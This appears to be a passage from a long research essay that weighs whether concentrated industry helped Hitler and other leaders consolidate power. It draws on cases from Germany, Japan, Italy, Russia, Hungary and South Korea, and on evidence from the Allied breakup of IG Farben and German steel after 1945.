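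Hayes calls the main claims of this interpretation half-truths. He agrees that the regime preferred inducements to force, but argues that executives learned from a few harsh examples what could happen if they refused. In 1933 the regime forced the sale of the aircraft maker Junkers. When steel companies resisted the loss of their ore fields in 1937, Göring made it clear that he might use the economic sabotage laws against their leaders, and the resistance collapsed.

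In October 1938 several leading industrialists met to discuss Göring's demand that industry raise its export earnings by a billion Reichsmarks in the coming year. He had threatened to appoint a commissioner who could seize parts of the economy that fell short. The unsigned memo of the meeting, apparently by Ernst Poensgen, chairman of United Steelworks, warned that business "never has been in such danger as today."

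Crane's argument could hold whether firms cooperated freely or out of fear. If they chose freely, many presumably cooperated for profit, as he suggests. If they acted out of fear, concentration could still have helped the regime, because it had fewer executives to threaten. A threat of prosecution was enough to make the leaders of the steel industry give way, even though they were among the most powerful businessmen in Germany. Crane similarly thinks the donations of 1933 helped consolidate Hitler's rule even if Göring extorted them.

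Hayes also writes that when executives worried about coercion, they usually worried less about a state takeover than about losing market position or specialized knowledge to a more cooperative competitor or a new state-backed firm. This makes it harder to argue that more competition would have protected Germany. In an industry with several rivals, each has a reason to cooperate before the others do, while the only rival a monopolist has to fear is one the state might create. With more companies, the regime would have had to win over more executives, but it would also have had more opportunities to play them off against each other.

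Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from after 1934, so it is more relevant to how the regime used its power than to how it consolidated that power. The forced sale of Junkers, an important exception, suggests that businessmen had some reason to fear the regime in its first year, before the army had sworn its oath to Hitler.

### Evidence from the occupiers and from other countries

Crane draws extensively on the reports of the Decartelization Branch, whose staff wanted to break up many of the companies they described. The historian Gerald Feldman warned that the occupiers' investigators wrote to support prosecutions and were trustbusters themselves. Wilfried Feldenkirchen, who wrote a history of Siemens, found that the assessments in the report on that company were inconsistent with later research. Crane checks the reports against business histories where he can, and notes that the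 reports also drew on records the occupiers had seized from German firms.

The problem affects some of Crane's claims more than others. The existence of the Nazi decrees doesn't depend on the occupiers' views, and Crane takes the details of IG Farben's reorganization from a business history. The statement that the Nazis were "helpless" without the big firms deserves more caution because it comes from a study that the War Department submitted to Congress in 1945, for hearings on how to eliminate Germany's resources for war.

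Even with perfect records, evidence from one country could not establish that concentration helps dictators. Most of the cartels came before the Nazis, but something else may have encouraged both. The economist Wilhelm Röpke traced the growth of German cartels to the late 1870s, when Bismarck began to promote hierarchy and central control throughout the economy. A country with that tradition might have been more willing to accept both cartels and a dictator.

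The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Stapp quotes, puts more weight on war, civil war, scapegoating and deflation than on industrial concentration. He asks how well concentration would predict dictatorship if one also counted Russia, China, Cuba, North Korea, Albania and Cambodia. Stapp expects the effect to be small. Crane claims only that concentration makes a takeover easier. A small effect would be a serious objection to the stronger claim that concentration is the main cause of dictatorship.

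Cartels alone do not produce a dictatorship. *Monopoly Menace*, a dissertation on western European cartels between 1918 and 1957, describes Britain, France and West Germany as the biggest and most cartelized economies in Europe, and Britain kept its parliamentary government throughout that period. But Crane's claim is about what happens after a leader like Hitler takes office, and none did in Britain. A better test would compare leaders who tried to remove democratic limits in economies with different degrees of concentration.

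## Evidence from Japan, Italy, Russia and other countries

If concentrated industry helps a ruler remove democratic limits, mechanisms like those Crane describes in Germany should appear in other countries where democracy failed, and democracy should fail more often in countries with concentrated industry. Japan is the closest comparison, because American officials blamed its industrial combines for militarism much as they blamed German cartels for Hitler.

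### Japan's zaibatsu and the collapse of party government

A large zaibatsu was a pyramid in which a family partnership at the top owned shares in a set of companies, which owned shares in further companies. Morck and Nakamura (2003), in *The History of Corporate Ownership in Japan*, show that a family could keep control with small stakes at each level. Mitsubishi's holding company owned an average of about 30 percent of its direct subsidiaries and 18 percent of the tier below, yet the Iwasaki family kept full control because it could dominate shareholder meetings.

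The zaibatsu were less dominant than their reputation suggests. Miyajima and Kawamoto (2010), in *The Competitive Capabilities and Cost of Prewar Business Groups*, calculate that Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo held about 19 percent of the assets of the 100 largest industrial firms in both 1921 and 1937. The share held by all business groups fell from about 40 percent to 35 percent. By this measure, concentration declined slightly during the years when parliamentary government collapsed. But the measure leaves out banking, and some markets became more concentrated. When the Suzuki trading group failed in 1927, Mitsui and Mitsubishi bought its most promising businesses, and three groups ended up with 84 percent of sugar production in Taiwan, then a Japanese colony.

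*The Breakdown of Democracy in 1930s Japan* (Young, 2023) attributes the collapse mainly to economic crisis, the army and the constitution. The 1889 constitution put the armed services directly under the emperor, which let them bypass the cabinet. In September 1931 officers of the Kwantung Army, Japan's garrison in Manchuria, staged an explosion on a Japanese railway, blamed Chinese troops and invaded without permission from Tokyo. The government later accepted the invasion, which was enormously popular. "National unity" cabinets soon replaced party cabinets, and by the end of the decade Japan was in effect a military dictatorship.

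Big business did contribute, mostly by discrediting the parties. Many Japanese believed that Mitsui and Mitsubishi had each bought one of the two main parties. In the fall of 1931 the zaibatsu banks speculated against the yen while the government struggled to keep it on the gold standard. News also came out that Mitsui had sold barbed wire to a Chinese army fighting Japanese troops in Shanghai, and the government did nothing about it. Young writes that people who had lost their jobs saw parliamentary democracy as working only for the rich and connected.

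The radical right turned this anger into violence. In 1921 rightists murdered Prime Minister Hara Takashi and Yasuda Zenjirō, who had founded one of the four biggest zaibatsu. In 1932 a group called the League of Blood killed Dan Takuma, the head of Mitsui. Radical army officers shared the anger, seeing the zaibatsu families as selfish capitalists who had corrupted politics. The Japanese case is closer to Hallgarten's idea that economic concentration helped fascism by causing resentment, which is not how any of Crane's five mechanisms works.

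### Whether the zaibatsu drove militarism or adapted to it

The case that the zaibatsu drove militarism depends largely on their profits. Morck and Nakamura write that the older groups expanded into chemicals and heavy industry in the 1930s because they saw immense opportunities in military demand, and sold shares in their subsidiaries to pay for it. Business leaders had also helped create the system later used to control industry. After the financial crisis of 1927, a government council on commerce and industry recommended forming cartels throughout the economy. A 1931 law let the government force every firm in an industry into a cartel if two thirds of the firms requested one. Military personnel later took over the committees that supervised these cartels. This is the closest parallel to Germany, where the Nazis adapted a cartel system that businessmen had wanted for their own reasons.

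But companies can profit from a war they did nothing to start, and the army often preferred other partners. In the 1930s several newer combines, many of them founded by engineers, raised money on the stock market and grew quickly in fields such as chemicals and machinery. Miyajima and Kawamoto estimate that such groups held 5.7 percent of large industrial firms' assets in 1921 and 13.6 percent in 1937. Nissan, the largest, had 51,804 shareholders by 1937. Its founder, Yoshisuke Aikawa, and his relatives owned only 4.5 percent of the company.

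According to Morck and Nakamura, the military government favored the Nissan combine because its ownership was widely spread, with no family owning it. Nissan became the Manchurian Heavy Industry Company, a joint venture with the Japanese and Manchurian governments, and received a monopoly on development projects in Manchuria.

The state then took away most of the older families' power over their own companies. From 1937 boards needed government approval for most important decisions, and in 1939 they lost the right to set dividends. A plan of September 1940 declared firms free from the control of shareholders. Under this system a planning agency sent production orders to each industry's control association, which passed them on to individual firms. A 1943 law on munitions companies made one person at each firm responsible for meeting its quota and let the government choose that person.

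Morck and Nakamura call the result essentially Stalinist, which probably goes too far. Business leaders attacked the 1940 plan as communist, and executives from the industries ran many of the control associations. The companies did well even as their owners lost control. Planners gave zaibatsu firms priority for resources, especially from 1939, and Miyajima and Kawamoto find that by 1942 the three oldest groups held 25.6 percent of the top 100 firms' assets.

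The view that the zaibatsu adapted to militarism fits this sequence better. Officers began the takeover in 1931 without needing the families' help, and much of the concentration came later, partly because the government wanted it. Japan had 1,402 banks in 1926, 377 in 1937 and 61 in 1945, after the government pursued a policy of one local bank per prefecture. That left the government with only a small group of bankers to control or replace. The families were still culpable, since their companies armed the regime and earned a great deal from doing so. But Japan is better evidence that a regime will concentrate industry to control it than that concentrated industry produced the regime.

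### Italian companies and the March on Rome

Mussolini became prime minister at the end of October 1922, after the king refused to sign a decree that would have let the army defend Rome against the Fascists. On October 28, the day of the March on Rome, several leading industrialists met Mussolini in Milan. Four days later Confindustria, the national employers' confederation, claimed "to have exerted a direct and pressing influence in favour of Mussolini's solution." Confindustria may have exaggerated its influence, since Mussolini had already won by then and it had reason to take credit.

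Foresti, Garbellini and Wirkierman (2017), in *The Value of Political Connections in Fascist Italy*, tried to measure what early ties to the party were worth during Mussolini's rise to power, which they date from 1921 to 1925. They ran an event study like the German one, using share prices in Milan from July 1922 to February 1923. They classified 19 of the 70 firms in their sample as connected.

Ferguson and Voth had started from known Nazi supporters, but Foresti and colleagues started from the companies. They recorded how many directors each pair of companies shared in 1921 and used an algorithm to sort the companies into ten clusters. Only one cluster did significantly better than the market after the March on Rome. They then studied the people who linked its companies and found ties to the Fascists. The electricity magnate Volpi di Misurata, for example, had financed the party in Venice,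 and the Perrone brothers of the engineering firm Ansaldo had helped fund Mussolini's newspaper.

After the march, shares in this cluster returned about 0.7 percentage points a week more than other shares, or about 0.5 points after controls for industry, market value, dividends and sensitivity to the market. The basic comparison showed no significant gap before the march. Over the roughly 14 weeks after it, these differences add up to about 10 percent without the controls and 7 percent with them, close to the 5 to 8 percent that Ferguson and Voth found in Germany over two months.

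The result is less convincing than the German one because Foresti and colleagues identified the winning cluster before they looked for its Fascist ties. A similar search might have found such ties in the other clusters too. Edison, an electricity company whose head had also helped finance Mussolini's newspaper, ended up in a cluster that they treated as unconnected. Several of the connected firms were also linked to Banco di Roma, a failing Catholic bank that Mussolini's government rescued, so their shares might have risen because of the rescue, regardless of their owners' politics. Foresti and colleagues suggest that the two explanations overlap, since saving the bank also saved sugar companies whose industry had supported Mussolini early.

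The most useful comparison for the question of concentration is company size. Connected German firms were much more valuable than the others, but in Italy connected and unconnected firms had almost the same average value. Company size may be the wrong measure for Italy, though. In 1922 the economist Piero Sraffa described Italian industry as clustering into large groups around banks, each controlled by a few people who owned very few of the shares. The sugar companies' association, which contributed to Mussolini's newspaper, was a cartel that set output quotas.

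Political ties became far more common under Mussolini's dictatorship. By 1941, 80 percent of the 150 largest Italian firms had a politician as an officer or director. When the regime fell and the new authorities barred former Fascist politicians from office, the connected firms significantly underperformed their peers, according to *Political connections cause resource misallocation*. This suggests the connections had been valuable, but it doesn't show whether the firms had helped Mussolini consolidate power or had only adapted to his rule.

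### Russia's television and oil owners

During the 1990s, a few men acquired much of Russia's oil, metals and private television. Vladimir Gusinsky's company Media-Most owned NTV, the main national channel outside the government's control. *Can Capitalism Save Democracy?* (Sinanoglu, Way and Levitsky, 2025) cites a finding that exposure to independent television in 1999 raised the combined vote for the major opposition parties by 6.3 percentage points.

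In June 2000, about five weeks after Vladimir Putin's inauguration as president, prosecutors jailed Gusinsky for three days on fraud charges. In July he agreed to sell Media-Most to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, and the press minister signed an annex promising an end to the prosecution. Gusinsky then left the country and disowned the agreement, but Gazprom took over NTV the following April. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that Russia had used Gusinsky's detention as a bargaining tool. Boris Berezovsky, who had great influence over ORT, the largest channel, also went abroad in 2000 and gave up his stake. Because the state already owned the third main channel, putting pressure on these two men gave it control of national television within a year.

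The authorities next arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos and Russia's richest man, who had begun to fund opposition parties. He was arrested in October 2003 and spent ten years in prison, while the state oil company Rosneft acquired Yukos's main production unit. Sinanoglu and colleagues write that Russian business leaders did almost nothing in response, even though the attack seriously threatened them. By the mid-2000s, well before official repression became as severe as it later did, the opposition could barely maintain a presence across the country.

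These cases fit the argument that a ruler benefits from having few owners to deal with. Each arrest was a warning to the remaining owners, who could hope to be spared if they stayed out of politics. Hayes found a similar effect in Germany.

The Russian cases also show how dispersed ownership might have weakened the opposition. NTV could challenge the government because a very rich man paid for it, and hundreds of small owners would have found it hard to run a national channel. Sinanoglu and colleagues blame the Kremlin's control of the courts, which left even the biggest businesses helpless. If they are right, smaller companies would have been just as easy to seize, although seizing them all would have taken more prosecutions.

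### Hungary's media after 2010

Viktor Orbán, who returned as Hungary's prime minister in 2010, relied much less on prosecutors. His government directed state advertising to friendly outlets, and businessmen close to him bought other outlets. In October 2016 the owner of *Népszabadság*, the leading opposition daily, abruptly stopped publishing it and later that month sold its publisher to a company associated with Lőrinc Mészáros, an old friend of Orbán's.

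Relying on one powerful ally proved risky for Orbán. Lajos Simicska, who owned much of the pro-government press, fell out with him in 2015 and turned his outlets against the government. The outlets lost their state advertising, and Simicska closed his main newspaper days after Orbán won the 2018 election. That November, pro-government owners donated more than 400 outlets to a single new foundation. The government declared the merger of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority.

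Hungary had a merger law, but the government could set it aside in important cases. Orbán's allies built up concentration over eight years by buying separate companies, rather than starting with it. Sinanoglu and colleagues describe how, elsewhere in the economy, Orbán's government gave an allied company a monopoly on the tobacco industry and awarded construction and tourism contracts to supporters.

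A count of outlets can hide common ownership. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) calculated market concentration (HHI) for news sites in ten countries, first treating every site as separate and then grouping sites by owner. Grouping can't lower the HHI, and it rose or stayed the same in all ten countries. But even the second calculation doesn't distinguish owners who depend on government contracts from other owners.

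Turkey's government used tax and financial regulators to similar effect. In 2004 a state insurance fund seized the assets of Cem Uzan, including the country's first private television channel, two years after he founded a rival party. British and American courts have also found against Uzan, so the seizure may not have been purely political. The media owner Aydın Doğan received a record fine of 3.8 billion lira after his outlets covered a scandal involving the ruling party's allies, and by 2018 his media group had passed to government supporters.

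Sinanoglu and colleagues conclude from such cases that governments capturing businesses threaten democracy more directly than businesses capturing governments. They also argue that oligarchies often form because a leader is already strong enough to hand assets to cronies. On this view, an authoritarian country's politics may have caused its concentration. They do not consider antitrust law a simple remedy, because leaders can use it against critics. They consider American companies particularly vulnerable because the US stock market has become so concentrated.

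### Sweden, South Korea and the problem of selection

Any test of whether concentrated industry endangers democracy has to include countries that had concentrated industry and kept, or gained, their democracy. Studying only countries where democracy failed can make almost any common trait look dangerous. Suppose that eight out of ten new dictatorships had concentrated industries, but so did 32 of the 40 democracies that survived. The rate would be 80 percent in both groups, so concentration would not help predict which democracies were likely to fail.

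Sweden is a clear counterexample to the claim that concentrated ownership leads to dictatorship. The Wallenberg family has controlled a large part of Swedish industry for generations, partly through shares with extra votes. Until 2004, a B share in the telecommunications company Ericsson had one thousandth of the voting power of an A share. The Social Democrats, who governed for most of the years from 1932 to 1976, left this structure largely in place, while unions, high taxes and labor agreements limited what owners could do with it. Sweden is a weaker counterexample to Crane's claim about consolidation, because no Swedish leader in those years tried to dismantle democracy from office.

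South Korea's military rulers used state-directed credit to build up the chaebol, family-controlled pyramids of companies that Morck and Nakamura consider essentially identical to Japan's zaibatsu. The groups depended heavily on the government. In 1985, banks under state influence cut off credit to Kukje, one of the largest, and the government broke it up, reportedly because its chairman had donated too little to causes favored by President Chun Doo-hwan.

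Yet in June 1987 mass protests forced the regime to accept direct presidential elections, and the other big groups survived the change. Miyajima and Kawamoto note that business groups made up a much smaller share of the economy in prewar Japan than in Korea. So business groups controlled more of Korea's economy when it became a democracy than they did of Japan's when its democracy collapsed.

Corrupt bargains between presidents and companies continued. In 2017 South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Park Geun-hye after a scandal over payments from Samsung and other groups. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, but the National Assembly voted it down within hours, and the court removed him the following April. Yoon led a country with a highly concentrated economy and failed in his attempt to escape democratic limits, and Sweden has had no such case. The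 case is only partly relevant to Crane's mechanisms, because Yoon, unlike Hitler, did not have months to strike deals with industry.

Private wealth can also pay for resistance. When Ukrainians protested election fraud in 2004, businesses supplied tents, heaters and food, along with thousands of video cameras to record irregularities. Ukraine's richest businessmen were divided among rival camps, which may have mattered more than their number.

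### Market power and democratic decline in 80 countries

Statistical studies can avoid the selection problem by including democracies that remained healthy. *(Market) power is (political) power!* (Basihos, 2025) compares market power with democracy scores in 80 countries from 1990 to 2019. It measures market power by the aggregate markup, the average amount by which companies' prices exceed their production costs, calculated from the accounts of more than 57,000 listed firms.

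A correlation between market power and democratic decline could mean that failing democracies let companies grow powerful. Basihos therefore used unexpected events at individual large firms, such as a new product or a supply problem. These can change a country's average markup because the largest firms account for so much of its economy. If the events have nothing to do with politics, any later change in democracy should come from the change in market power.

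Basihos estimates that rising market power explains about a quarter of the recent global decline in democracy. For the United States since 1995, she puts the share at nearly 42 percent. She finds that almost all of the effect comes from the top 5 percent of firms by revenue, while a general rise in markups across all firms has no discernible impact. She also links market power to corruption, less clean elections and media bias, but finds no significant effect on the rule of law.

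The assumption that events at large firms are unrelated to politics is doubtful for some countries. Khodorkovsky's arrest was both a sudden shock to one of Russia's largest companies and an attack on the opposition. Where governments reward and punish big companies, a political change could affect both a firm's profits and the country's democracy score. Some scholars also question how reliable measures of democratic backsliding are, according to *Global Challenges to Democracy*. Markups are also not the same as concentration, since a company with many rivals may still charge high prices for a popular brand.

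Even if the estimates are right, they mainly concern companies that buy influence over governments. Basihos did not test whether concentration helps a sitting leader remove the remaining checks on their power. Her results can therefore be compatible with those of Sinanoglu and colleagues, who accept that corporate influence may lower the quality of democracy but consider government control over business the greater danger.

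Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, used another large cross-national dataset to examine inequality as a source of democratic erosion. Basihos tested whether the two explanations are linked, with powerful companies weakening democracy by making incomes less equal, and found no support for this.

Other recent work suggests that market concentration can affect politics by changing how people vote. Researchers writing in ProMarket find that it makes small business owners and their families more likely to vote for far-right parties, but not significantly more likely to vote for the left. They suggest that the owners fear losing social status along with their firms. Turner described much the same fear among the small businessmen who supported Hitler.

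## The breakup of German industry after 1945

The Allies broke up German industry partly on the reasoning that if its concentration had helped Hitler consolidate power, splitting it up should make it harder for a later ruler to do the same. At the Potsdam Conference in August 1945 they agreed to decentralize the German economy and eliminate its "excessive concentration of economic power," especially cartels, syndicates and trusts. They also wanted to stop Germany from waging another war. That called for different measures, such as demolishing arms factories, which would not break up cartels.

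### The Decartelization Branch

On November 30, 1945, the Allied Control Council, the joint governing body of the four occupying powers, seized IG Farben's property under its Law No. 9 and ordered a committee to oversee the company's dispersal. On December 15, the US military government set up the Decartelization Branch, which had 94 lawyers and investigators at its peak. According to a March 1946 statement of aims, quoted by Crane, the branch was supposed to teach Germans that political democracy cannot long outlast economic democracy. Its plans were fairly moderate. It expected sizable industrial units to survive and thought the number of independent companies might rise only slightly.

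A law of February 12, 1947, gave the branch firmer legal authority. The following month, the branch completed a three-volume report that recommended limiting chains of holding companies, abolishing interlocking directorships and ending the banks' practice of voting other people's shares. It also identified about 70 more companies and cartel organizations as possible targets, but it had achieved little against them when a reorganization effectively ended the program in 1949. The branch's findings had more effect in the United States, where they influenced the stricter merger law of 1950.

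Crane counts the breakup of IG Farben as the program's one substantial success and dates it to 1945. The Allies seized the company that year but did not divide it into independent corporations until the winter of 1951–52, after the branch had closed.

### Why most of the targets escaped

The branch belonged to a military government whose economic officials largely opposed its work. Lawrence Wilkinson, a leading businessman among them, argued that applying American antitrust doctrine across the German economy would be futile and would slow the recovery. General Lucius Clay, the military governor, repeatedly sided with the businessmen. When the branch's chief, Richard Bronson, proposed breaking up ball bearing and locomotive firms, Clay told him to apply a "rule of reason" that put German recovery and relief for American taxpayers first. This ruled out both breakups. In American antitrust law,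 courts use the rule of reason to judge how a practice affects competition, which was not Clay's concern here.

The New York Times then reported that Clay had ordered a halt to decartelization. Clay denied it, but the military government still cut the branch's staff, and 19 of its members sent him a letter of protest. Clay wanted a German market economy free of cartels, but he objected to breaking up large producers while the United States was paying to support Germany.

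Some critics also suspected favoritism. In December 1945 Senator Kilgore charged that American economic officials, many of whom came from leading industrial and financial firms, still sympathized with their old cartel partners and hoped to resume business with them. James Martin, who resigned as the branch's chief in 1947, told The New York Times that monopolistic American corporations were influencing the military government to protect their German associates. Clay denied this too. The officials' backgrounds are well documented but are weak evidence of favoritism, because businessmen who disliked antitrust law at home would probably have opposed it in Germany even without old partners to protect.

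John Stedman, secretary of the committee that investigated the program's failure, gave four reasons in a 1950 article that Crane summarizes:

- American officials disagreed about the program's purpose. Some wanted to punish Germany or destroy its capacity for war, while others wanted a strong ally against the Soviet Union. Stedman thought the only proper aim was to make Germany democratic, and that Clay never understood this.
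- The Germans did not support the program. They had little experience of a competitive economy, and in 1949 German lawyers were still writing to Americans to ask where they could learn about antitrust law.
- The other occupying powers gave little help. The British did not want to lose government control over industry, partly because they hoped to protect their own trade.
- Many of the American officials responsible for the program had no enthusiasm for it.

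Crane adds that an army is centralized and authoritarian, so its preference for concentrated industry was probably inevitable. But the British attitude suggests that civilian governments can have the same preference. Any government that wants to direct an economy quickly may find it easier to deal with a few large firms.

### How 75 companies became three

After the seizure, each occupying power controlled the IG Farben plants in its zone. BASF's main works were in the French zone, Bayer's in the British and Hoechst's in the American. The Soviets began dismantling their plants, while the Western powers became increasingly protective of theirs. In 1950 Stedman called the breakup of 1945 "largely theoretical" and wrote that the units were collaborating more closely than they had in 1945. Poege (2022), in *Competition and Innovation*, considers this an exaggeration but agrees that the Allies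 did not settle the breakup until the early 1950s.

In August 1948 the American and British authorities instructed a new German panel to keep the successor companies as small as possible. This was interpreted in a German memorandum as a plan for about 75 companies, although other accounts give the number as 50. Müller explains in *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy* how the panel helped reduce that number to three large companies and some smaller ones.

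The Allies excluded German government agencies from the breakup to keep political conflicts from interfering, but they accepted businessmen because they needed their expertise. German officials and IG Farben's directors discussed whom to suggest, and the Allies appointed a panel of seven that included a deputy director of IG Farben's Leverkusen plant. The chairman, Hermann Bücher, had run the electrical company AEG and had been a close friend of Carl Bosch, IG Farben's founder. In a private letter, Bücher wrote that he had taken the job in Bosch's memory and would do all he could "to prevent what he has built up from falling apart."

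The panel started work in January 1949 and soon told the Allies that it could not meet their deadline, because a currency reform had made the companies' balance sheets hard to assess. It used the extra time to change the test for dividing the company. It looked for the largest plant that could not be divided and used that as the standard for the others, rather than making each business as small as possible. It decided that this plant was Leverkusen, Bayer's main site, so the other successors had to be large as well. The managers of several other plants asked to run independent firms, but Bücher and his colleague Gustav Brecht raised doubts about research costs and the plants' dependence on one another.

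Hermann Pünder, who headed the German economic administration in the American and British zones, accepted this arrangement and kept in touch with the panel privately. According to Müller, Pünder and other officials believed that a future West German state would need large exporters to support its trade balance. They were willing to let businessmen make an important public decision if that would preserve such companies. French officials also preferred a powerful BASF with ties to French business over many small firms. In return for minority shareholdings, they opposed American demands for further spin-offs.

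Bücher's letters leave little doubt about what he intended, but his effect on the outcome is less certain. The historian Raymond Stokes, whom Poege quotes, thought the occupation zones had already made the three big works the likely successors. British support for Bayer also helped defeat a separate plan to put the synthetic fiber plants into one company. The panel probably did more to prevent a split into dozens of firms than to determine that there would be three large ones.

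The Western Allies issued the legal framework for dividing IG Farben, Law No. 35, on August 28, 1950, though Schöne (1950) noted in *Liquidation statt Neuordnung* that the detailed rules were still missing. Hoechst and Bayer were incorporated in December 1951 and BASF on January 30, 1952, alongside about a dozen smaller businesses. IG Farben's shareholders received shares in every successor, so the new competitors at first had the same owners. Each successor got mainly the patents its own plants had produced, plus free licenses to the others' patents.

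The breakup made the industry less concentrated, but historians and economists disagree about how much the successors competed. Müller describes a tacit division of labor in products such as nitrogen and plastics, and says the management boards stayed in contact and kept making agreements. Poege finds from product catalogs that the breakup created considerable competition, and notes that all three companies invested heavily in plastics and synthetic fibers. He accepts that they did not compete as hard as they could have. Still, they did not fully restore their cartel, and the 1952 structure lasted without major changes until 1970.

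### Patents before and after the breakup

Poege tested whether innovation increased most in the technologies where the breakup reduced concentration most. He digitized German patents from 1925 to 1961 and sorted those related to chemistry into 135 technology classes, such as synthetic plastics and pesticides. Patents cover the whole industry, including firms that published no accounts.

He calculated each class's HHI from companies' shares of prewar patents rather than sales. He did this first with IG Farben as one company and then as if the 1952 breakup had already happened. Most IG Farben patents listed their inventors, so he could assign up to 90 percent of them to the future successors, mainly by where the inventors lived. A class's exposure to the breakup is the difference between the two scores. In indigo dyes, the HHI falls from 5,910 to 1,582. In the most exposed quarter of classes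 it falls by an average of 1,195 points, compared with 23 in the rest. Using prewar patents keeps wartime changes and the companies' later adjustments out of the measure.

In simplified form, Poege estimated this equation:

log(Yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + γₜ + βₜDᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the number of patents in class i that companies applied for in year t and later received. Poege gave more weight to patents whose text resembled later patents more than earlier ones, a sign of influence. αᵢ captures lasting differences between classes, γₜ captures changes that affected all classes in a given year, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. Dᵢ is the logarithm of the class's exposure, and βₜ measures how strongly exposure was associated with patenting in year t.

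The method assumes that patenting in exposed and unexposed classes would have followed parallel trends without the breakup. The data are consistent with this, since the most exposed classes averaged about 50 patents a year before the war and the others about 47, and both groups developed similarly until 1952. They then diverged gradually, as one would expect if new research took time to produce inventions. Poege left out wartime applications, which the patent office processed only in the 1950s. The office was closed from 1945 to 1947.

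His main estimates compare the years just before and after the breakup, with 1925–1939 as the baseline:

| Patents counted | β, 1948–1951 | β, 1952–1961 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.039 | 0.069 | 0.107 |
| Applicants outside IG Farben | 0.003 | 0.092 | 0.089 |
| Domestic, with historical controls | −0.109 | 0.030 | 0.140 |
| Foreign, with historical controls | 0.072 | 0.148 | 0.076 |

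All the changes in the last column are statistically significant. For a class where the breakup lowered the HHI by 200 points, the estimate for all applicants implies 77 percent more patents than in a class with no change, or about 36 more a year. The equivalent figure for firms outside IG Farben, which account for most of the overall increase, is about 60 percent.

The figures for domestic patents are harder to interpret because some of the gain could be a delayed recovery from the war. Patenting by Germans in the exposed classes had fallen behind after the war, and by 1952–1961 it was only slightly above its prewar level relative to other classes. Poege replies that the increase began only after the breakup and remains when he controls for war damage, the Allied dismantling of factories and the loss of East Germany. With those controls, the estimate for outside firms rises slightly, from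 0.089 to 0.098. Leaving out plastics, which the Allies had regulated heavily, gives 0.086.

Exposure might also reflect IG Farben's skill at choosing promising technologies, which could have grown quickly anyway. To check, Poege calculated exposure from IG Farben's patents alone, which removes the effect of how much the company had invested in a field. A second version used only how those patents were spread across the western occupation zones, whose borders were unrelated to chemistry. In both versions, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a typical difference between classes, raised patenting by around 20 percent.

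Companies may also have filed more patents without inventing more, because they now had more rivals to guard against. Something like this happened at first, when the number of patents jumped right after the breakup and their average quality fell. But quality recovered within a few years, and the quality-weighted count kept rising.

Poege argues that breaking up IG Farben led other companies to invent more because its successors became more innovative and other firms built on their work. Among 355 firms, the increase in patenting was clearest at those that had worked on the same technologies as IG Farben. Selling competing products made no significant difference once he took shared technology into account. The successors' own patenting also rose after 1952 compared with a benchmark he built from the German electronics industry, whose two leading firms the Allies had not broken up. However,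 there were too few successors for this comparison to establish that the breakup was the cause.

Ederer (2021), in *Discussion of "Competition and Innovation"*, reviewed an earlier draft of Poege's study, which also reported that prices fell and new suppliers entered the market. He doubted Poege's premise that the Allies broke up IG Farben because of its military importance rather than for ordinary antitrust reasons. If officials had split the company where they expected competition to work best, the results could partly reflect their choices. The test based on occupation zones reduces this concern, and Ederer considered the study very informative either way. He also cautioned that it does not show that breaking up dominant companies in general would help innovation.

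Poege did not study politics, and patents don't measure whether Bayer, BASF and Hoechst had less influence over the West German government than IG Farben would have had. Successful innovation may have given the three companies more money to spend on lobbying.

### Steel and the banks

The Allies also broke up the steel industry under a separate program. About a dozen combines had produced more than 90 percent of Germany's steel and 60 percent of its coal, according to the *Report by Albert Bureau on the demerging of the German steel industry* (1951). Bureau directed iron and steel policy at the French industry ministry, so he had an interest in seeing these companies broken up, but his report describes in detail how the Allies did it.

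The British seized combines that made 97 percent of the steel in their zone. In 1947 and 1948 they put 24 new management companies in charge of the main factories, which the old combines still owned. Trade unionists sat on the new companies' boards, an arrangement that German law adopted for the industry in 1951. Law No. 75 of November 1948 then ordered the liquidation of the combines in the American and British zones. The Allied High Commission's Law No. 27 of 1950 replaced it and extended the program to the French zone.

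United Steelworks, the largest combine, was to become 13 independent steel companies, only four of which would have their own coal mines. The largest would make 2 million tonnes of steel a year, compared with 8 million for the old combine. The Allies had to compromise on coal but still planned to cut the share of German coal output tied to steel companies from 60 to 20 percent. Bureau complained that the old combines had delayed the law for months after the German government had practically accepted it.

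He was unsure whether the breakup would last. He put his hopes in new managers and in the 1951 treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community and set rules on cartels and mergers. Poelmans's *Changes in the Structure of Coal and Steel Industries under the ECSC* describes keeping West German heavy industry small as one of the community's main aims.

Steel companies nevertheless soon began to merge again. August Thyssen-Hütte, once part of United Steelworks, took majority stakes in four other steel producers between 1956 and 1968, according to its successor, thyssenkrupp. When the last of these mergers was announced, TIME's *West Germany* reported that it would create the world's fourth-largest steel company, and that 29 German producers had spent the past year coordinating their sales and investments through four regional cartels. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of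 20 December 1973* then let Thyssen buy Rheinstahl, another steel producer, when the group already held shares in 166 companies. Supporters of the mergers pointed to fierce competition in the steel market, which suggests that the new groups faced stronger rivals than United Steelworks had.

According to Bureau, the big banks had influenced industry by voting on behalf of their clients at shareholder meetings, and owned very little of the steel combines themselves. At the steel company Hoesch, Deutsche Bank represented about 30 percent of shareholders. The Allies split Deutsche Bank, Dresdner Bank and Commerzbank into regional banks in 1947 and 1948, but all three had largely reunited by 1958.

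### The competition law of 1957

Breaking up companies did nothing to stop the new firms from forming cartels. West Germany addressed this with the Act against Restraints of Competition of 1957, which prohibited cartels with some exceptions. The ban was a major change, because German courts had once enforced cartel agreements as contracts.

The law had German as well as American roots. The ordoliberals, a group of economists and lawyers associated with Freiburg, believed that markets stay competitive only if a strong state prevents private companies from dominating them. Their leaders, including Walter Eucken and Franz Böhm, influenced Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister. Erhard's first draft of the law, prepared soon after West Germany was founded in 1949, would have strictly banned cartels and required the breakup of dominant companies. The Allies had also pressed the government by demanding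 a cartel law before they would let it take part in decisions on deconcentration.

*Monopoly Menace* argues that historians have overstated the American contribution, because German trade unions, Christian Democrats and ordoliberals had all called for controls on cartels before the occupation. But the US military government also helped by vetoing the main alternative, public ownership of major industries, which several German states wanted. Competition law then became another way to limit private economic power.

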